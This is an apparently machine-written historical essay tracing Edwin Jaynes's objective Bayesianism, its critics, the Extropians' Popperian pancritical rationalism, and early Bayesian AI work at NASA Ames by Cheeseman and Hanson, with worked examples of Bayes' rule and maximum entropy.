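# How Jaynes's Bayesianism became the default theory of knowledge in early AI safety

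## Probability as logic: what Jaynes taught

Bayesianism is the view that beliefs should come in degrees, which should obey the rules of probability and change by a formula called Bayes' rule when evidence arrives. Statisticians and philosophers have long argued over it. Many of the people who first wrote about the dangers of very capable AI made it their theory of knowledge. Early writing on AI risk came largely from the mailing lists of transhumanists, people who hope to enlarge human powers and lifespans through technology. The first theory of knowledge that transhumanists set out came from the philosopher Karl Popper, who denied that evidence ever makes a theory probable. Between about 1999 and 2009, part of that community adopted Bayesianism instead. Its best-known writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine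 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

These writers admired Edwin T. Jaynes (1922–1998), a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis, more than any other Bayesian. Jaynes went further than most Bayesians in holding that probability theory extends ordinary logic to cases where information is incomplete, and that the same information always fixes the same probabilities. Philosophers call this stronger view objective Bayesianism. How much he caused Bayesianism's adoption in early AI safety is an open question, since the economics and AI textbooks of the time taught similar ideas.

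### Bayes' rule

Suppose 1% of people have a disease. A test comes back positive for 98% of the people who have it and 10% of those who do not. If someone tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and 98 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 990 also test positive. So of the 1,088 people who test positive, only 98, or about 9%, are ill. This is surprisingly low for a fairly good test because healthy people outnumber ill people by 99 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false positives than true ones.

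Bayes' rule does the same sum in general. Write P(H | E) for the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, here 1%. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, here 98%. P(E) is the probability of the evidence whether or not the hypothesis is true. Here it is 98% of the 1% who are ill plus 10% of the 99% who are healthy, or 10.88%. The answer, 9%, then becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. A second positive result, from an independent test, would raise it to about 49%.

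Statisticians agree on this arithmetic but disagree about where it applies. The prior in the example came from a head count, but no such count can give the prior probability that a particular man robbed a particular shop, or that a theory in physics is true. Bayesians apply the rule to these cases too, using P for a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Jaynes argued for some forty years that this is legitimate, and in fact required.

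### A robot that reasons

Jaynes (2003) opens *Probability Theory*, published five years after his death, with a policeman on a dark street who hears a burglar alarm, sees a jewelry store with a broken window, and watches a masked man crawl out with a bag of jewels. The policeman decides at once that the man is a thief. His conclusion does not follow by deductive logic, since the man might own the store and have been walking home from a masquerade without his key when a passing truck threw a stone through the window. Yet almost anyone would agree with the policeman, and Jaynes wanted to find the rules that justify his reasoning.

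Jaynes asked how one would design a robot that reasons from incomplete information, so that he could keep the quirks of human psychology out of his argument. The robot's degrees of plausibility must be real numbers, since a machine has to store them as some physical quantity. Its reasoning must agree qualitatively with common sense, so if new information makes A more plausible without changing the plausibility of B given A, "A and B" cannot become less plausible. It must also be consistent, by which he meant that two valid routes to a conclusion give the same answer, that the robot never leaves out relevant evidence, and that it assigns equal plausibilities to equivalent states of knowledge.

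In the second chapter of *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (1995) set out to show that these demands, though they look weak, are enough to determine the rules of probability. Readers could download the chapter years before the book appeared. Its argument follows a 1946 paper by another physicist, Richard Cox, which *Maximum Entropy* (2009) calls "small yet monumental".

It starts from the plausibility of "A and B". This cannot depend only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B taken separately. It is quite plausible that the next person you meet has a blue left eye, and quite plausible that they have a brown right eye, but hardly plausible that they have both. So the robot needs the plausibility of B, and then the plausibility of A once it has accepted B. Call the function that combines these two numbers F. Now take three propositions. The robot can join the first two and then add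 the third, or join the last two and then add the first, and consistency demands the same answer either way:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Cox knew what follows from this equation. If F is smooth and increasing, then some rescaling of the plausibilities turns F into plain multiplication. On the new scale certainty has to be 1, and one may set impossibility at 0. A second argument of the same type covers "not A", and shows that on a suitable version of the scale the plausibilities of A and "not A" add up to 1. Write P for the rescaled numbers, and they obey two rules:

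P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C)

P(A | C) + P(not A | C) = 1

The first is the product rule and the second is the sum rule. Since "A and B" is the same proposition as "B and A", one can write the product rule in two ways. Setting them equal and dividing gives Bayes' rule, which also explains the policeman's reasoning. Evidence can make a hypothesis much more probable only when that evidence would be very improbable if the hypothesis were false, and no policeman has ever seen an innocent man behave like that.

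The rules connect probabilities with one another, but a calculation needs numbers to start from. The last part of the consistency requirement provides them. If the robot knows that exactly one of n possibilities is true and has no information that favours any of them, swapping their labels leaves its state of knowledge unchanged, so it must give each the same number, 1/n. Jaynes, following Keynes, called this the principle of indifference, and he started calling the rescaled numbers probabilities only after it had given them definite values. If an urn holds ten balls and three are black, the chance of drawing a black one is 3/10. Jaynes acknowledged that two chapters of reasoning had brought him back to where Laplace had started some 180 years earlier.

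Jaynes thought he had given probabilities authority. On his account, a probability is "subjective" only in the sense that it describes a state of knowledge rather than anything a physicist could measure. That knowledge belongs to the robot, or to "anyone else who is given the same information" and reasons by the same requirements. A person with the same information who arrives at a different number has broken one of those requirements. This is a very strong claim, because it rules out reasonable disagreement between people who have the same evidence. The requirements are also harder to meet than they look. Any two logically equivalent propositions must get the same plausibility, even when proving their equivalence takes a huge amount of work, a difficulty that later writers call the problem of logical omniscience.

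Jaynes used Cox's theorems to criticize AI researchers, among others. Many AI programs of the 1980s attached "confidence factors" to their conclusions and combined them by rules of thumb. In his 1990 paper *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes mocked a program named GURU that offered users seven rules for combining two such factors. He wrote that Cox's theorems apply to anyone who represents plausibility by real numbers, and that any rule not equivalent to the product rule will eventually produce contradictions. He predicted that AI would keep struggling until it returned to Bayesian probability.

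### What Cox's theorem needs

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern of Cornell University cast doubt on Cox's theorem in 1999 by publishing a counterexample, which he restated later that year in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* (Halpern 1999). He built a measure of belief over a finite set of possibilities. It runs from 0 to 1, the belief in "not V" is always 1 minus the belief in V, and the belief in a conjunction is a smooth, increasing function of only the two numbers that Cox and Jaynes used. Yet no rescaling turns the measure into a probability.

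The gap is in the equation for F. The argument about three propositions proves the equation only for values of x, y and z that are plausibilities of the robot's actual propositions. A finite set of propositions supplies only finitely many such triples and leaves F unconstrained between them, but solving the equation requires it to hold everywhere. The mathematician Jeff Paris had closed the gap in a 1994 proof by assuming that the available triples come arbitrarily close to every possible triple. That assumption requires infinitely many propositions, which is awkward for Jaynes, who insisted on starting from finite sets and distrusted everything else. In *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, Terenin and Draper (2015) state that Jaynes's proof as written is incorrect, and that most of the correct proofs do not cover a case as simple as the roll of two dice.

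Cox himself fared somewhat better than his followers. Paul Snow, another researcher on uncertain reasoning, pointed out that Cox's 1946 paper openly assumes the equation for all values. Halpern conceded the point but added that it made matters worse. Once F is smooth and satisfies the equation everywhere, F is already multiplication on a different scale, so Cox had assumed much of what the theorem was supposed to prove. In a mailing-list message of May 1999, which Halpern (1999) quoted in *Re: counterexample to cox*, Snow also complained that later writers had turned Cox's work into a law that obliges everyone to hold a single probability distribution, though Cox had held other views. Kevin Van Horn, who would become one of the main repairers of the theorem, replied on the list that Cox's own views hardly mattered and that ideas must be judged on their merits.

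Halpern himself suggested some repairs. One can imagine adding enough irrelevant coin tosses to a finite problem to fill the gaps, or require the same F for every problem the robot might meet. He thought the second fit Cox's and Jaynes's outlook, but he still found the assumptions strong. Terenin and Draper replaced the requirement for infinitely many propositions with an axiom that the theory must stay consistent if the same event were to happen again, and their version covers the dice.

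The cleanest repair drops Cox's machinery altogether. Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, does not assume that plausibilities are real numbers, or even that one can always rank two of them. He asks for four things:

- Logically equivalent statements have equal plausibility.
- Introducing a new symbol by definition changes nothing.
- Adding irrelevant information changes nothing.
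- If A implies B but B does not imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

From these he proves that plausibilities must follow the rules of probability, and he also derives specific values. The probability of A given a premise X is the number of possible cases where both are true, divided by the number where X is true. Suppose you know only that it rained or the sprinkler ran. Three cases fit (rain alone, sprinkler alone, or both), and it rained in two of them, so the probability of rain is 2/3.

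The sprinkler example also shows a limitation of the result. Nobody who has lived in a dry country would answer 2/3. Getting a sensible answer requires writing everything one knows about rain and sprinklers into the premise as exact propositions, and Van Horn explicitly leaves open whether background knowledge can always be written that way. His theorem also covers only finite problems.

Halpern found a gap in a proof, but others have filled it in more than one way, so the mathematics is in decent shape. The premises are more disputed. If plausibilities are real numbers, the robot must be able to rank any two propositions, say a war in 2050 against a given conjecture about prime numbers, and Halpern calls that a strong assumption. The statistician Glenn Shafer rejects it along with two others, and the philosopher Mark Colyvan objects that the whole construction assumes every proposition is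 either true or false. Rejecting these premises is not self-contradictory, though Jaynes tended to write as if it were.

### Maximum entropy

The robot can assign probabilities by indifference only when it has no reason to prefer any possibility to another. Usually it has some relevant information, and Jaynes's most original proposal was a method for assigning probabilities in that case. He liked to explain the method with a die.

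Suppose you know that the average roll of a certain die is 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5, and you know nothing else about it. What probability should each face get? Many answers fit. The die might show three half the time and six the other half. But someone who settled on that would be claiming a great deal that they do not know. Jaynes's advice was to choose, among all the distributions that fit, the one that is least committed, and he measured lack of commitment by entropy, a quantity that the engineer Claude Shannon had introduced in 1948:

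H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₆ log p₆)

Entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal and zero when one of them is 1. If the average has to be 4.5, entropy reaches its maximum when each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the face before it:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average 3.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Average 4.5 | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

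The top row is just the principle of indifference again, which makes maximum entropy look like its natural extension.

Critics have found it arbitrary to maximise entropy rather than some other quantity. Minimising the sum of the squared probabilities also spreads belief around. For an average of 4.5, it gives face one a probability of 0.024 and face six 0.310, which seems no less sensible. For an average of 5, however, the same formula gives face one a negative probability and has to be patched. Jaynes gave a better defence of entropy by counting the ways each distribution could arise. A thousand rolls with an average of 4.5 might contain 54 ones, 79 twos, 114 threes, 166 fours, 240 fives and 347 sixes, which can occur in about 10⁶⁹⁴ different orders. Five hundred threes and five hundred sixes also average 4.5, but they can occur in only about 10²⁹⁹ orders. Among distributions with a given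 average, the one with the highest entropy can arise in by far the most ways.

This is a good argument, but the count treats every sequence of rolls as equally likely to begin with. That assumption suits a fair die, and an average of 4.5 over a thousand rolls is overwhelming evidence that the die is not fair. A Bayesian who started with some credence in various kinds of loaded dice would generally get different numbers.

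Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in 1971 that the method conflicts with the rules of probability themselves. In the die example, before you learn the average, indifference gives faces one and six a combined probability of one third. After you learn that the average is 4.5, the method gives them 0.054 + 0.347, or about 0.40. Their combined probability rises in the same way for every average other than 3.5. But your present credence has to equal the weighted average of the credences you expect to hold after learning more, so it cannot be certain to rise. The method therefore satisfies this rule only if you were certain from the start that the average would be 3.5.

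Jaynes replied in a 1978 essay, *Where Do We Stand on Maximum Entropy?*, that his critics had confused two kinds of information. An observed average over many rolls is an event and should be handled with Bayes' rule. The 4.5 in his problem is a condition on the robot's own probabilities, not an event, so it has no prior probability and nobody can average over it. This distinction saves the method from contradiction but limits its use, since people mostly learn about averages by watching dice.

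Jaynes also defended maximum entropy more modestly, and I think more persuasively to a working scientist, as a tool for the early stage of an inquiry. He wrote that a Bayesian calculation needs a model, which usually goes beyond the data, while maximum entropy uses only a list of the possibilities and the evidence in hand. If the model's extra hypotheses are true, the Bayesian result will be better than the one from maximum entropy, and if they are false it will probably be worse. He could also point to statistical mechanics, the physics of heat and large numbers of particles, where maximum entropy reproduces the standard results. But he called the general problem of turning information into probabilities open-ended, and one of the most important in current research. This is in tension with the claim that the same information always fixes the same probabilities. The claim may be true, but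 nobody knows how to work out those probabilities for most real information.

### The mind projection fallacy

If probabilities describe information, then it is a mistake to look for them in the world. Jaynes called this mistake the mind projection fallacy and recalled that the idea came to him in late 1987, after some forty years of vague discomfort. People commit the fallacy when they take either something they have imagined for a real property of nature or their own ignorance for a real indefiniteness in nature.

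Jaynes held that "this coin has a one-half chance of landing heads" describes the speaker's knowledge, even though it sounds like a statement about the coin, such as "this coin weighs six grams". Someone who knew exactly how the same coin was tossed could predict the result better. Jaynes blamed the confusion partly on English grammar, which lets speakers slip without noticing from describing how things strike them ("the room is noisy") to asserting that something exists ("there is noise in the room"). When the mathematician Mark Kac wondered why nature should prepare particles in such a peculiar probability distribution, Kac thought Jaynes was joking when he replied that nature "does not prepare distributions, factorized or otherwise; she prepares states".

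The sound of raindrops on a window makes it nearly certain that there are clouds overhead, although the sound does not cause the clouds. Jaynes treats this as an ordinary inference, but anyone who reads probabilities as physical tendencies has trouble saying what this probability is a tendency of.

Jaynes's argument was weaker when he applied it to quantum mechanics. He said that physicists who hold that some events have no cause are committing the second form of the fallacy, because an experiment can only fail to find a cause. He was right that experiments can't rule out every possible cause, but experiments on entangled particles have ruled out, under standard assumptions, all hidden causes that act only locally. Many physicists believe in real chance because of that evidence, not because of a confusion about words.

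### From belief to action

Probabilities tell the robot what to believe. To choose what to do it also needs some measure of how good or bad each outcome would be, which economists call utility. The expected utility of an action is the average of these scores, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes that action, and U(o) is the outcome's score. An agent that always picks the action with the highest total is an expected utility maximiser. In the medical example, suppose untreated illness scores −100, treatment scores −5 whether or not the patient is ill, and being healthy and untreated scores 0. Before the test, when the chance of illness is 1%, doing nothing has an expected utility of −1, which is better than treatment's −5. After the positive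 result, the expected utility of doing nothing falls to about −9, so treatment is better.

The idea goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, and Jaynes accepted it without making it central. In an essay from the mid-1980s, excerpted in the blog series *Sunday Bayes*, he credited Herodotus with the thought that a decision favoured by the evidence at the time can be wise even if it ends in disaster. His book leaves decision theory to two chapters in its second part, where one of the headings is "Decision theory is not fundamental". Jaynes's robot is mainly a reasoner, and the picture of AI as a machine that maximises a score also has other sources.

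### Three opponents

Jaynes's views were closest to those of the subjective Bayesians, whose leading figure was the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti began with a bet in which you name a price for a ticket that pays 1 if a proposition is true, and an opponent decides whether to buy the ticket from you or make you buy it. Suppose you price tickets on rain and on no rain at 0.6 each. The opponent sells you both for 1.2, exactly one pays out, and you lose 0.2 whatever the weather. Prices that follow the rules of probability protect you from such sure losses, and philosophers call this reasoning a coherence argument. De Finetti required nothing more than avoiding sure losses. One doctor may start with a 1% credence in the disease and another with 20%; after the same positive test they reach 9% and 71%, and neither has made a mistake. Jaynes thought they must have had different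 information, or else one of them had reasoned badly. *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, a review in Physics Today, accordingly put him in an "objective degree-of-belief" school. Jaynes wrote that he had long thought he agreed closely with de Finetti, and was surprised to find that little of that agreement was left beyond a loose philosophical sympathy.

Jaynes argued against frequentists throughout his career. They hold that a probability is a long-run frequency, judge a method by how often it errs in repeated use, and decline to give probabilities to hypotheses, because a hypothesis is simply true or false. Jaynes tried to show that this view was absurd with an example of two medical researchers. One decides in advance to stop after 100 patients, and the other plans to continue until the cure rate is clearly above 60%. Both stop at 100 patients with 70 cures. A frequentist analyses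 the two trials differently, because the results that could have occurred were different in each. A Bayesian says that the same data support the same conclusion, whatever the researchers planned. The example is effective, but Jaynes was asking what this one set of data supports, while frequentists were asking how far to trust the procedure. Trials that stop when the results look good will mislead more often over the years, which matters to a regulator who has to approve hundreds of drugs.

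Popper's view was the furthest from Jaynes's. His falsificationism holds that evidence never confirms a theory or makes it probable; scientists can only test theories and sometimes refute them. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can establish. He also argued that a law about unlimited cases has probability zero on any finite evidence, and that scientists should want bold theories, which are improbable because they rule out so much. In Jaynes's system, if A implies B and B turns out to be true, A becomes more plausible. Popper rejected this inference. Refutation is the extreme case in Jaynes's system, where a probability drops to zero. The two also disagreed about what chances are. Popper developed what Terenin and Draper call an objective propensity theory, in which probabilities are physical tendencies, and Jaynes considered this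 a plain case of mind projection. Popper's follower W. W. Bartley extended falsificationism into pancritical rationalism, which leaves every belief open to criticism, including pancritical rationalism itself. The first organised transhumanists adopted Bartley's version.

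## The Extropians' first theory of knowledge: critical rationalism, 1988 to 1998

The first transhumanists to organise called themselves Extropians. In 1988 Max More and Tom Bell, graduate students in California, started a magazine called *Extropy*. Bell had coined the word as an opposite to entropy, and More used it as a loose metaphor for growth in intelligence, order and vitality. The index in Reboil's *Extropy* covers 17 issues up to 1996, which included articles on nanotechnology, digital cash, private law and copying minds into computers. More and his friends added an institute, a series of conferences and a mailing list, where many people who later wrote about AI safety first argued with one another. The Observer (1995) reported that the members included programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians. According to James Hughes in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*,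 most of them had never met another Extropian and took part only through the list.

More came to Popper through Ayn Rand, the novelist whose philosophy, Objectivism, rests all knowledge on axioms about existence, identity and consciousness. Rojas-Cortés, in *Max More y la coherencia filosófica del inmortalismo extropiano*, follows the scholar Salomé Bour in dating the change to 1993, when the computer scientist Mark Miller recommended Bartley's work to More. By then More thought that Rand's axioms put some beliefs beyond question, and that Popper's theory also had a gap. More, who edited *Extropy*, therefore settled on a theory of knowledge about five years after it began publication. He presented the theory in 1994 at EXTRO 1, the institute's first conference, in the paper "Pancritical Rationalism: An Extropic Metacontext for Memetic Progress".

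### A rationalism without foundations

If you give a reason for a belief, someone can ask for a reason for that reason. You can go on forever, go round in a circle, or stop at something that has no support. The ancient Greek Sceptics used this regress to argue that nobody can justify anything. It is especially awkward for rationalists, because if everyone has to stop somewhere on faith, they can hardly criticise where other people stop. Cannon (2011), in *Dynamic Faith in Pancritical Rationalism*, quotes More, who asked in the 1994 paper why you shouldn't take as your standard "the proclamations of the Pope, or the urgings of your feelings".

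Popper had more or less accepted the point. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he wrote that no argument can compel people to listen to arguments, and that choosing to listen is a moral decision. Bartley thought this conceded too much. In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962) he rejected the demand for justification altogether. The regress only threatens people who think a belief needs support before anyone may hold it. In Bartley's view, a belief can come from anywhere, and a rational person keeps it as long as it survives criticism. Pancritical rationalism itself needs no justification either, provided that its supporters let people criticize it.

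An entry in the Extropians' FAQ, which Daniel Ust quoted at length in *Comments on the FAQ* (1999), explained how to apply critical rationalism. One first asks whether an idea contradicts itself, and then whether it conflicts with observations that other people can repeat. If two ideas pass both tests, one asks which better solves the original problem and which is simpler or more elegant. The entry treated these tests as conjectures themselves, which had done better than their rivals.

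Even the law of non-contradiction, that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, starts out as a conjecture. If you give it up, showing that a claim leads to a contradiction no longer counts against the claim, and critical argument becomes impossible. The law stays because every alternative is worse. The entry did not extend this reasoning to the law of the excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false, since people could still argue without it.

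"Metacontext" was Bartley's word for the intellectual environment in which traditions of thought grow. *popper and bartley and the philosophy of classical liberalism* (2010) compares it to a seed-bed where some plants thrive and others die, and argues that free thought does badly wherever people expect an authority to justify beliefs. A meme, in Richard Dawkins's sense, is an idea that spreads by copying, so More was proposing an environment in which ideas would compete and criticism would eliminate the bad ones. His cautionary example was Rand's followers, who officially prized independent thought but in his view had become dogmatists suffering from "a hardening of the orthodoxies".

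### Is it circular?

Gregory Houston, a member of the list, complained in February 1997 that More had turned reason into a kind of god. He argued that reason may be open to criticism, but that More would accept only rational criticism of it, which is circular. More replied the next day that there was "no circularity here, only a spiral of argumentation". He said reason is a procedure that people can apply to itself and improve.

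More was right that this is not a vicious circle. Circularity ruins a proof, because the conclusion is already among the premises, but Bartley was not offering a proof. His method could also have failed its own test, as the rule "believe only what experiments have established" does, since no experiment has established it. Still, passing such a test is fairly weak evidence for a method. Someone with a poor sense of what counts as a good objection will use that same sense to examine it, and may well find nothing wrong.

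Ust made a better objection when he asked why anyone should prefer Ockham's razor, the advice to choose the simpler theory, to reading tea leaves. The reason is presumably that the razor picks theories that fit the facts. But then the pancritical rationalist is using observation to judge everything else, and has let a foundation in "through the back door". A follower of Bartley can answer that observations are open to question too, since a stick that looks bent in water turns out to be straight when you take it out. But it takes another observation to show this, so the senses as a whole still have a special position. Ust concluded that knowledge needs foundations. It seems safer to conclude that everyone relies on something at any given moment, and can still question it later.

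Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, argued that nobody can criticise anything without trusting that words have meaning, and he called this trust faith. The same distinction answers him, since a person can rely on language while doubting some theory of how it works. The law of non-contradiction is a harder case. More conceded in 1994 that someone might find a standard that even a pancritical rationalist must treat as beyond criticism, though he doubted it. If criticism is impossible without the law, then any criticism of the law has to assume it, and the law seems to be such a standard. A few logicians argue that some contradictions are true, so perhaps people can criticise the law, but the Extropians' own defence of it makes it hard to see how.

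Bartley also had critics among Popper's admirers. Diller (2015), in *Pancritical rationalism*, points out that Bartley told people to abandon a position once the argument for it turned out to be invalid. That makes sense only if positions need supporting arguments, which Bartley denied they do, and an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. Bayesians handle this case more easily, because when an argument for a claim fails, their credence in the claim falls back towards what it was before they heard the argument.

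### Better theories, but how likely?

The list argued about Popper as well as Bartley. Reilly Jones, who reviewed books for *Extropy*, started a thread called "Questioning Popperianism" in March 1995. In *Popper's 'Scientific' Irrationalism*, Jones (1997) attacked Popper again, citing an essay about the Australian philosopher David Stove. Lee Daniel Crocker quoted the essay's claim that Popper had robbed science of its foundation and turned its "dazzling string of successes" into a series of problems and guesses. Jones also reposted the philosopher Elliott Sober's objection that falsifiability requires a special class of observation sentences that one can pick out in advance. Robert Schrader quoted this objection back to him with some mockery.

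Popper had plenty of defenders. A member posting as Guru George argued that experience can test a theory only by deduction, from a failed prediction to a false theory, since Hume had shown that no comparable logic leads from past cases to future ones. Crocker, whose reply Jones quoted, accused Stove of cowardice for refusing to admit that everything people do is a gamble on what they call knowledge. Max More denied that Popper was an irrationalist. He thought Popper had protected science by giving it a basis that did not depend on induction, and that a theory is better the more it is exposed to refutation and survives. But he allowed that "Popper no doubt is not complete", and suggested combining Popper's ideas with those of the philosopher Paul Churchland.

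More's use of "better" raises a problem. Suppose an engineer has to build a bridge using one of two theories of metal fatigue, both of which have survived every test so far. Popper's criteria would let her identify which theory made the riskier predictions. But he denied that surviving tests makes a theory more probable, so it is unclear why she should rely on that theory for her bridge. And if every act is a gamble, as Crocker said, she would want to know the odds. Bayesians had an answer, and Amara Graps and others would take it up in 2002 under the heading "Popper vs. Bayesian statistics".

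The engineer can at least run more tests. The Extropians were mostly interested in technologies that nobody had built, and few of the relevant theories had been tested. Falsificationists can propose and criticise conjectures about such technologies but cannot say how likely the conjectures are, whereas Bayesians can assign them probabilities, though these may be very unreliable.

### Two versions of the Extropian Principles

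More first published the closest thing the Extropians had to a creed in 1990 and kept revising it. In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, More (1998) wrote that "no single principle can serve as the source or standard of truth", and neither can any person, institution or book. He held that all beliefs are fallible and that Extropians should keep re-examining even their own intellectual standards. Jaynes thought nearly the opposite, that one set of rules governs all reasoning from incomplete information. A pancritical rationalist could use those rules as one more way of finding mistakes, but would want to know why anyone had to follow them.

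This comes close to epistemic pluralism, the view that good reasoning uses several methods, none of which is the standard for all the others. Pluralism describes More's view of where ideas come from better than his view of how to judge them. He told Houston that a hypothesis could come from "divine inspiration", drunkenness or a hot tub, but that it had to be tested by reason. In version 3.0 he treated emotions similarly, as unconscious information processing that may or may not be accurate.

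The 1995 version, 2.6, was more of a mixture. Its reading list included neither Bartley nor Popper, although More had given his paper on Bartley the year before. He praised critical inquiry, suggested studying decision theory and game theory to learn the benefits of cooperation, and recommended "General Semantics, fuzzy logic, and other guides to effective thinking". Alfred Korzybski developed General Semantics in the 1930s to train people not to confuse words with the things they stand for. It has something in common with Jaynes's warnings about the mind projection fallacy.

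Fuzzy logic is further from Jaynes because it drops his assumption that every proposition is either true or false, and lets a statement be partly true. The review of Bart Kosko's book *Fuzzy Thinking* in *Short works* (1996) gives the example of someone who is 70% tall and 30% not tall. This is different from a 70% probability of being tall, because the word "tall" is vague and measuring the person more accurately would not settle the question. Fuzzy logicians usually give "A and B" the lower of the two values, so this person is also 30% "tall and not tall", whereas probability theory always gives a contradiction zero. Kosko also spoke at the second EXTRO conference and joined the institute's advisory council. More recalled that he and Bell had met him earlier, when he gave a guest lecture in their graduate seminar.

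By 1998 More had replaced General Semantics and fuzzy logic with "critical and creative thinking skills", dropped the mention of decision theory, and made rational thinking a principle of its own. The reading list now had Kosko's book under science and *The Retreat to Commitment* under philosophy. It also had Popper's *The Open Society*, under economics and society, but none of his philosophy of science. Neither version's reading list has a textbook on probability or statistics.

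It is hard to know how many Extropians shared More's theory of knowledge. In January 1998, list member Bartley Troyan called pancritical rationalism "the scaffolding upon which Extropian epistemology is based". But More (2013) wrote in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that transhumanists had never had a universally accepted epistemology, and that pancritical rationalism had substantial support alongside pragmatism and a small group still loyal to Rand.

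Rojas-Cortés argues that Extropianism was dogmatic despite this, because More kept adding to it without critically revising its foundations. The charge seems unfair to the *Principles*, which changed a good deal between 1995 and 1998, but it has some force against More's optimism. In an essay of 1991–92, More wrote that optimism is more than a "detached assessment of objective probability", and that only "an iron-clad demonstration of impossibility" would stop an optimist. This is fine as advice about motivation, but as a way of forming beliefs it protects one conclusion from almost all criticism, and both Bartley and Jaynes would have objected to that.

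### Many experiments and no master plan

In version 3.0, More applied critical rationalism to society, which to him meant keeping every institution open to improvement. He argued that people should change institutions voluntarily and one at a time, because nobody can foresee all the effects of changing a complex system. He also thought that trying many solutions at once, which he called "social parallel processing", works better than a central plan. He rejected experts who wanted to run other people's lives, and described Extropians as "radical in intent but cautious in approach".

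Popper had defended piecemeal reform in much the same terms, but More did not need Popper to reach this position. Version 2.6 had a principle called Spontaneous Order, which praised free markets in language close to that of the economist Friedrich Hayek. More wrote there that progress requires the different sources of information and points of view that "evolve in spontaneous orders". In 1998 he renamed the principle Open Society and kept the sentence, but changed this phrase to "flourish in open societies". So the distrust of central planning came first, and critical rationalism gave him a more general argument for it. The two traditions were close, since Bartley was also the first general editor of Hayek's collected works.

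For technology, this meant trying many things in many places and correcting mistakes as they appeared. In both versions More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" but refused to hold progress back. The approach has a good record with medicines and aircraft, where people have learned much from failures. It requires that someone survive each mistake and learn from it, and More did not discuss what to do about a technology whose mistakes people might not survive. He mentioned artificial intelligence once in the text of each version, in a list of things that would speed up progress, which also included "swift electronic communications" and neuroscience.

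## Jaynes reaches the transhumanists and displaces Popper, 1985 to 2002

Robin Hanson, a contributor to Max More's magazine *Extropy*, was working on Bayesian software at NASA's Ames Research Center while More was revising the Extropian Principles. Hanson's CV lists degrees in physics and philosophy of science, five years of machine learning research at Lockheed, and then research in Bayesian statistics at Ames from 1989 to 1993. In the winter of 1992 he published an article in *Extropy* about "idea futures", markets in which people would bet on disputed claims so that the odds would show the current consensus. Through him the Extropians had a direct link to people who used Bayes' rule in their jobs.

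### Probability at NASA

According to Morris (2003), in *Bayesian Research at the NASA Ames Research Center, Computational Sciences Division*, Bayesian work at Ames began in 1985, and Peter Cheeseman led its first major project. That same year Cheeseman, writing from the research institute SRI International, published a polemic titled *In Defense of Probability*. Most AI researchers then wrote programs that reasoned by logic. They had invented new schemes to handle uncertainty, including certainty factors, default logic and the fuzzy logic that More would still recommend to Extropians ten years later. Cheeseman (1985) called all of these unnecessary, because "probability is all that is needed".

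Cheeseman defined a probability as a measure of an entity's belief in a proposition, given particular evidence, and held that ideal believers with the same information should arrive at the same value. This was also Jaynes's position. Cheeseman cited Cox for the rules of probability and Jaynes for maximum entropy.

Cheeseman's best example came from a medical program. An expert had told its designers that three features of a bacterium supported the diagnosis of *Streptococcus* to degree 0.7, but the expert became uneasy when they inferred that the same features supported "not *Streptococcus*" to degree 0.3. The designers concluded that a program should keep evidence for a hypothesis separate from evidence against it. Cheeseman replied that they had forgotten the prior. If 1% of such infections are *Streptococcus*, the three features raise that probability to 70% and lower the probability of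 anything else from 99% to 30%, so the 0.3 isn't evidence against the diagnosis.

Cheeseman was less convincing about where priors come from. If you know only that a ship is somewhere in the Atlantic, he wrote, you should give equal areas equal probability. He took the ocean to be roughly diamond-shaped, so the ship is more likely to be at an equatorial latitude than a polar one. Suppose the ship is then ordered to a particular latitude, but interference scrambles the message. Cheeseman would now give every latitude the same probability, which makes a position near the equator less likely than before. He wanted to show that people can work out which possibilities to treat as equal by carefully considering what they know. But the listener doesn't know how the sender chose the latitude, and treating all latitudes alike is still a guess about that choice. Cheeseman acknowledged that assigning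 priors had historically been the main source of difficulty.

At Ames his group applied the theory in AutoClass, a program that sorts data into classes without being given the classes or their number. From the records of a thousand patients, it can look for groups with similar symptoms, and each group may turn out to have a different disease. Choosing the number of groups is difficult because adding more nearly always improves the fit. A thousand groups of one patient each would fit the data perfectly but be useless.

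Hanson, Stutz and Cheeseman (1991), in *Bayesian Classification Theory*, set out the solution. In simplified form, AutoClass scores each possible number of classes n by its joint probability with the data E:

P(n and E) = P(n) × ∫ P(E | n, v) p(v | n) dv

Here v stands for the model's adjustable settings, such as the size of each class and the average temperature of the patients in it. The different values of n get nearly equal priors, so the comparison between them depends mainly on the integral, which is the average fit over all the settings the model allows, each weighted by its prior. An extra class adds more settings, most of which fit the data badly and lower the average, so the score rises only if the extra class makes the model fit the data much better.

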